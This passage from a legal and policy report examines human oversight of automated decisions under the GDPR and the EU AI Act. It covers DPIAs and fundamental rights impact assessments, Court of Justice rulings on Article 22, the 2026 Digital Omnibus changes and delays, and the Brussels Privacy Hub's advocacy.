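That consequence gives a controller a reason not to look closely. Lazcoz and De Hert concede that DPIAs are "mainly self-assessment governance tools", although data protection authorities can inspect them. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish a DPIA. They must seek affected people's views only "where appropriate", and consult the authority in advance only if a high risk would remain despite their safeguards. A bank could describe its reviewers' training at length, leave out the error rate and hear no objection for years. N°32 is therefore more useful as a guide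 to what authorities should demand than as a prediction of what controllers will do unprompted.

Anna Levitina, a lawyer and doctoral researcher in Barcelona, builds on N°32 in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), but criticises the law itself. Levitina argues that both laws require human overseers but do too little to ensure that they are good at the job. The GDPR sets no qualifications for them. The AI Act requires competence and training, but Levitina fears these requirements could exist "only on paper", because deployers don't have to include overseers explicitly in their accountability measures. Levitina wants impact assessments to cover the overseers too, with job descriptions, regular performance reviews and records of why they overrode the software.

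Most of these proposals would make a DPIA more informative, and performance reviews could supply the figures missing in the bank example. Levitina also wants criteria for overseers' "moral character", which would be much harder to assess fairly than their error rates. The criticism of the AI Act is a little too strong, since the Act requires overseers to be competent, and a deployer that ignores this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, the Act sets no standard for how well overseers must perform.

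Researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested how well human overseers perform in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). In their experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some got recommendations from a system designed to be fair, others from one that discriminated. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with participants and experts.

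Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the unit that ran the study. Human oversight therefore did not filter out the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in decisions, but participants' own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

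The experiment supports N°32's main point that having a qualified person present proves very little. It also shows the value of comparing groups of decisions, since no single hiring decision would have revealed that the overseers treated both systems alike. But automation bias is only part of the explanation. In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which means many of them relied on their own, sometimes biased, judgement. A DPIA that checks only for excessive trust in software would miss this. In the invented example, every reversal corrected a mistake, but real reviewers can also reverse correct decisions.

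### Article 22 in the Court of Justice

The abstract of N°32 calls Article 22 "an unenforceable second-class right". The rest of the paper is more hopeful, but there was little case law to draw on. The EU Court of Justice had never decided a case that depended on Article 22 or its 1995 predecessor. In a 2014 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court had interpreted the old rule narrowly, and some scholars inferred that even token human involvement would be enough to avoid it.

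The Court of Justice took a much broader view in December 2023, in another case about SCHUFA (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the law would have a gap, because the bank doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The Court also confirmed the paper's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

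The judgment also fits N°32 because the Court gave more weight to a pattern of decisions than to whether a bank employee had looked at this particular application. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. However, the Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender counts as drawing on it "strongly", so the line between advice and decision is still unclear.

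In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, in a form that an ordinary person can understand. A complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling comes close to the legibility that Malgieri and Comandé had defended eight years earlier.

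After these two judgments, "unenforceable" is no longer accurate. Both cases began with individuals who asked what a company had done with their data, and their requests brought the controllers to account. In N°32, Lazcoz and De Hert had expected more from the accountability of controllers than from individual rights. Article 22 still has a large gap, which Lazcoz and De Hert had noticed. If a person contributes meaningfully to the decision, the GDPR's special right to an explanation of automated decisions doesn't apply, even if the software contributed more.

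### Oversight in the final AI Act

Lazcoz and De Hert concluded that the 2021 proposal for the AI Act would make it easier for controllers to prove that their human review was meaningful. Under the GDPR, a controller such as a bank has to arrange human review of whatever software it has bought, even if the software makes review nearly impossible. The proposal would require the provider to design a high-risk system so that people could understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider would also have to tell the user how to oversee the system, and the user would have to use that information in its data protection impact assessment.

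Article 14 of the final Act keeps this design, with small changes. Overseers must be able to "properly" understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations. The proposal had said "fully", which was probably unrealistic. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a low standard, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether the bias occurs.

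Lazcoz and De Hert had pointed out in a footnote that the proposal mentioned the competence, training and authority of overseers only in a recital, which is not legally binding. Article 26 now requires deployers to choose people with those qualities and to give them the necessary support. It also keeps the link to the DPIA. Deployers must monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider, much as Lazcoz and De Hert had hoped.

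The final Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists in decisions about them, and Article 86 lets many of them ask for an explanation of the system's role. As Levitina notes, the duty to inform covers systems that only assist a human decision, so it reaches some people whom the GDPR leaves uninformed. Levitina worries that providers will avoid these duties by claiming that their software does not materially influence decisions, since systems without such influence can be exempt from the high-risk category. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most providers of credit scores should not be able to use it.

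### The proposed change to Article 22

In October 2021, Lazcoz and De Hert proposed rewriting Article 22 to cover any decision made "without meaningful human intervention". The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would instead turn the prohibition into a statement of when solely automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

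One argument for this is that a bank could always hire more staff to assess loans, so on a strict reading it could almost never call automation "necessary" for a contract. But the amendment would make it easier to replace review before a decision with review on request, which Lazcoz and De Hert consider weaker protection. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban.

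National governments appear to have rejected the proposed change to the structure of Article 22. Their first compromise text dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* nor Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) mentions Article 22 among the points agreed, so the change probably stayed out. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. The current Article 22 continues to apply until they reach an agreement.

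## The Hub in the EU policy debate, 2021 to 2026

While lawmakers negotiated the AI Act, the Hub held a conference with two of the people responsible for it, commented on a draft and collected signatures for an open letter. The letter asked for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the Act included in Article 27 in a weaker form than the Hub wanted. The working papers are much harder to connect to anything lawmakers did.

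### Working papers and reports

It is unclear whether any public body has cited N°22, N°29, N°31 or N°32. A citation in a Commission document, or by a regulator or an Advocate General (an adviser to the Court of Justice), would show that an official had found a paper useful, but not that it had changed the outcome. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, compares human oversight under the GDPR and the AI Act, which is the subject of N°32, but cites only the laws themselves on that point. For conflicts between the two laws, it relies on CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the law professor Philipp Hacker. One study is too little evidence to conclude that officials ignored the papers.

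The Hub responded to legislation faster in reports it published outside the working paper series. In *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) commented on the national governments' first compromise text about a week after it appeared. They found "lights and shadows, but also some gaps". The compromise text already extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, as the final Act does, so at least that change did not result from the report.

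The Hub's best-documented access to lawmakers came through a different report, which was not a working paper and did not concern AI. In December 2021 the Hub published an analysis of the Commission's plans for electronic identity, by Alessandro Ortalda, Niko Tsakalakis and Lina Jasmontaite. The Hub says that because of this report, Malgieri represented it at a European Parliament meeting on the bill in February 2022.

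### The 2021 symposium

The Hub and the Future of Privacy Forum held their annual symposium online on 16 November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. More than 560 people registered. The keynote speakers were Brando Benifei, the rapporteur steering the bill through Parliament, and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and industry. Malgieri moderated their panel.

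Two further panels covered AI regulation around the world and which uses of AI to ban. The contents of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2021* (2022) include a Brazilian bill, the American standards agency NIST, and the choice between banning facial recognition and judging each use separately. De Hert and Bouchagiar had published N°29 on that choice a month earlier.

The timing was good because Parliament was still far from settling its position. But Benifei and Sioli heard from many people in those years, so their presence shows only that the Hub could put its views to them.

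### Unlawful until justified

The panel on bans drew on a 2021 *New York Times* article by Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, an American law professor. In December 2021 the two gave a talk called "Unlawful AI… 'until proven otherwise'", and they later developed the idea in *Computer Law & Security Review*.

Malgieri and Pasquale want high-risk AI systems to be licensed before anyone uses them, whereas regulators often act only after a system has caused harm. A developer would have to prove to a licensing agency that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory and suited to its purpose, and that people could correct its mistakes. Without that proof, the system would remain unlawful. The symposium report calls licensing the "tertium quid", or third option, between banning AI and not banning it.

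The best reason for this is that the developer has the evidence. The company that built a loan-screening system can test it on thousands of applicants, but a person whose application fails can't. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to assess a high-risk system before they sell it. However, most providers of the systems listed in Annex III, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, assess their own, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessment.

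The main objection is that licensing would delay useful systems along with harmful ones, and that the agencies would need criteria and expert staff they don't have. Large companies could also bear the cost and the wait more easily than small ones.

Events since 2021 support this objection. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for technical standards for high-risk AI. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). If the EU had required licences, agencies would have had to keep high-risk systems off the market all that time or approve them without agreed criteria. Licensing works for medicines partly because regulators know what a clinical trial has to show. Licensing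 a few AI systems first, such as police facial recognition, would be more realistic than starting with everything in Annex III.

### The 2023 appeal

A FRIA is a milder version of the same idea. An organisation has to assess the risks to people's rights before using a system, but nobody has to approve the result. Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the governments' common position included a FRIA. Parliament added one in June 2023 for almost all deployers of high-risk systems. Its text would have barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a way to mitigate the risks.

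Malgieri, Tiani and Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, feared that this would not survive the final negotiations. They started an appeal, which the Hub published on 12 September 2023, according to Holistic AI's *EU AI Act*. The Hub announced it with "over 100" academic signatories. By 27 September there were more than 150, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). The signatories included Niels van Dijk, who had co-written N°22 and directs the d.pia.lab, a VUB laboratory on impact assessments.

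The signatories wanted negotiators to keep and strengthen Parliament's version, and made four demands about how the FRIA should work. Holistic AI also mentions a request to coordinate the FRIA with the impact assessments that EU law already required. Lawmakers met some of these demands more fully than others.

| Demand | Final AI Act | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A duty for public and private institutions | Covers public bodies but only some private companies, such as those that provide public services or score borrowers | Partly |
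| Clear parameters | Article 27 lists what to describe, including who is at risk, how people will oversee the system and what to do if harm occurs, but gives no method for weighing the risks | Partly |
| Meaningful public summaries | Public authorities must put a summary in an EU database, with exemptions for police and migration authorities; private deployers need not publish anything | Partly |
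| Participation of affected people, especially vulnerable ones | A recital suggests involving them where appropriate, but no article requires it | No |
| Involvement of independent public authorities | Deployers must send the results to a market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve or audit them | Barely |
| Coordination with existing assessments | The FRIA can build on a DPIA | Yes |

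The limit on private deployers matters most. A city council that uses high-risk software to sort job applicants must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a supermarket chain that uses the same software doesn't have to.

The clearest defeat was over the participation of affected people in fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Malgieri had worked on vulnerable people for years, and in 2022 the Hub launched an international observatory on their data protection. Parliament's version would have made most deployers notify representatives of the people affected and give them six weeks to respond. Article 27 of the final Act doesn't require this, so a bank can write its FRIA without consulting any borrowers.

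### Who else wanted a FRIA

Many organisations had asked for the same thing, several before the Hub did. Human Rights Watch joined 149 other groups in July 2023 in calling for mandatory FRIAs, according to its *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023). Their appeal, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, went further than Parliament's version on publishing assessments, as it would have required every public and private deployer of a high-risk system to publish its own. In August the legal consultancy AWO (2023) disputed the claim that existing law made the FRIA unnecessary.

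Two weeks after the Hub's appeal, more than 60 organisations backed European Civic Forum's letter *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023). In November, a month before the political agreement, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, warned negotiators against weakening Parliament's text, arguing that a weaker FRIA would make equality law harder to enforce.

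The Hub therefore cannot be credited with Article 27. Parliament had adopted the idea three months before the appeal, and negotiators then narrowed it despite the appeal. The signatories may still have helped keep some form of FRIA in the Act, since the governments' position contained none. Notes or testimony from the negotiators would be the best evidence of the appeal's influence, and the similarity between the letter and the law is no substitute.

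The Hub had a more specific opportunity after the Act passed, because Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to write a template for the assessment. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out elements for a model template. In May 2025 the Hub ran a workshop with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, described in CPDP's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the AI Act*. A coalition of campaigners, academics and human rights institutions presented a draft method meant to inform the AI Office's template. The organisers planned to test with participants, including the AI Office and national governments, whether the method could help deployers judge how severe and likely a harm was.

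This work could matter more than the 2023 letter. Article 27 does not prescribe a method, so the thoroughness of a typical FRIA will depend largely on the questions in the template. If the AI Office adopts distinctive questions from the coalition's draft, the draft's influence will also be easier to trace.

### Does a FRIA duplicate a DPIA?

Graux and colleagues argue that the requirements often overlap. An organisation may have to write both a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for one system, under different procedures and authorities. Their example is a public employer that buys recruitment software. It needs a DPIA because it processes applicants' data and a FRIA because it is a public body. If the provider later changes the software, it is unclear whether the employer must redo both, even though it didn't choose the change and may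 not understand it. Graux and colleagues argue that such burdens fall hardest on small firms and recommend that authorities recognise one assessment for the purposes of the other.

They also acknowledge that the two laws are not strictly inconsistent, and that far fewer situations require a FRIA than a DPIA. The second point weakens the argument about small firms, because most of them neither provide public services nor score borrowers. The public employer in the example would still have to describe the same software and the same applicants twice.

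AWO had already replied in 2023 that lawmakers could easily resolve any overlap. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with eight other organisations, explains why one assessment can't simply replace the other. A good DPIA considers all fundamental rights, but most controllers concentrate on data security. A DPIA can also miss harm that comes from a system's design, from non-personal data or from the decision to automate at all. For example, a benefits office could protect its files perfectly and still use software that leaves claimants no practical way to challenge a refusal.

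Lawmakers chose a compromise in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, keeps the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) but lets deployers cite or copy the relevant sections of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The AI Office's template must also allow this. EDRi worries that deployers will claim that the DPIA covers everything and skip the rest of the FRIA.

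The amendment is a sensible answer to the complaint about paperwork. It permits references to a DPIA only where the DPIA already meets a requirement of Article 27, so a deployer that skips the article's other requirements breaks the law. But authorities don't have to check each FRIA, and outsiders would find it hard to challenge a vague reference to an unpublished DPIA. The public summaries and independent involvement that the appeal demanded would have helped.

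### The delay to December 2027

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to begin.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and much police software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

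The postponed provisions include Article 27 and the rules on human oversight in Articles 14 and 26. If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A bank using an old credit-scoring system might therefore not need a FRIA for years. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

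The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Critics on both sides were dissatisfied with the changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". EDRi thinks the EU should have helped organisations comply on time, and that providers now have a reason to rush systems onto the market before the deadline.

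The official reason is convincing for providers, who would otherwise have to guess how accurate or robust a system must be. It is weaker for the FRIA, because a council doesn't need a technical standard to describe whom its software affects or how they can complain. The council does, however, need information about the system's risks that providers don't yet have to supply. The GDPR's duties still apply, so a council or bank may need a DPIA in the meantime.
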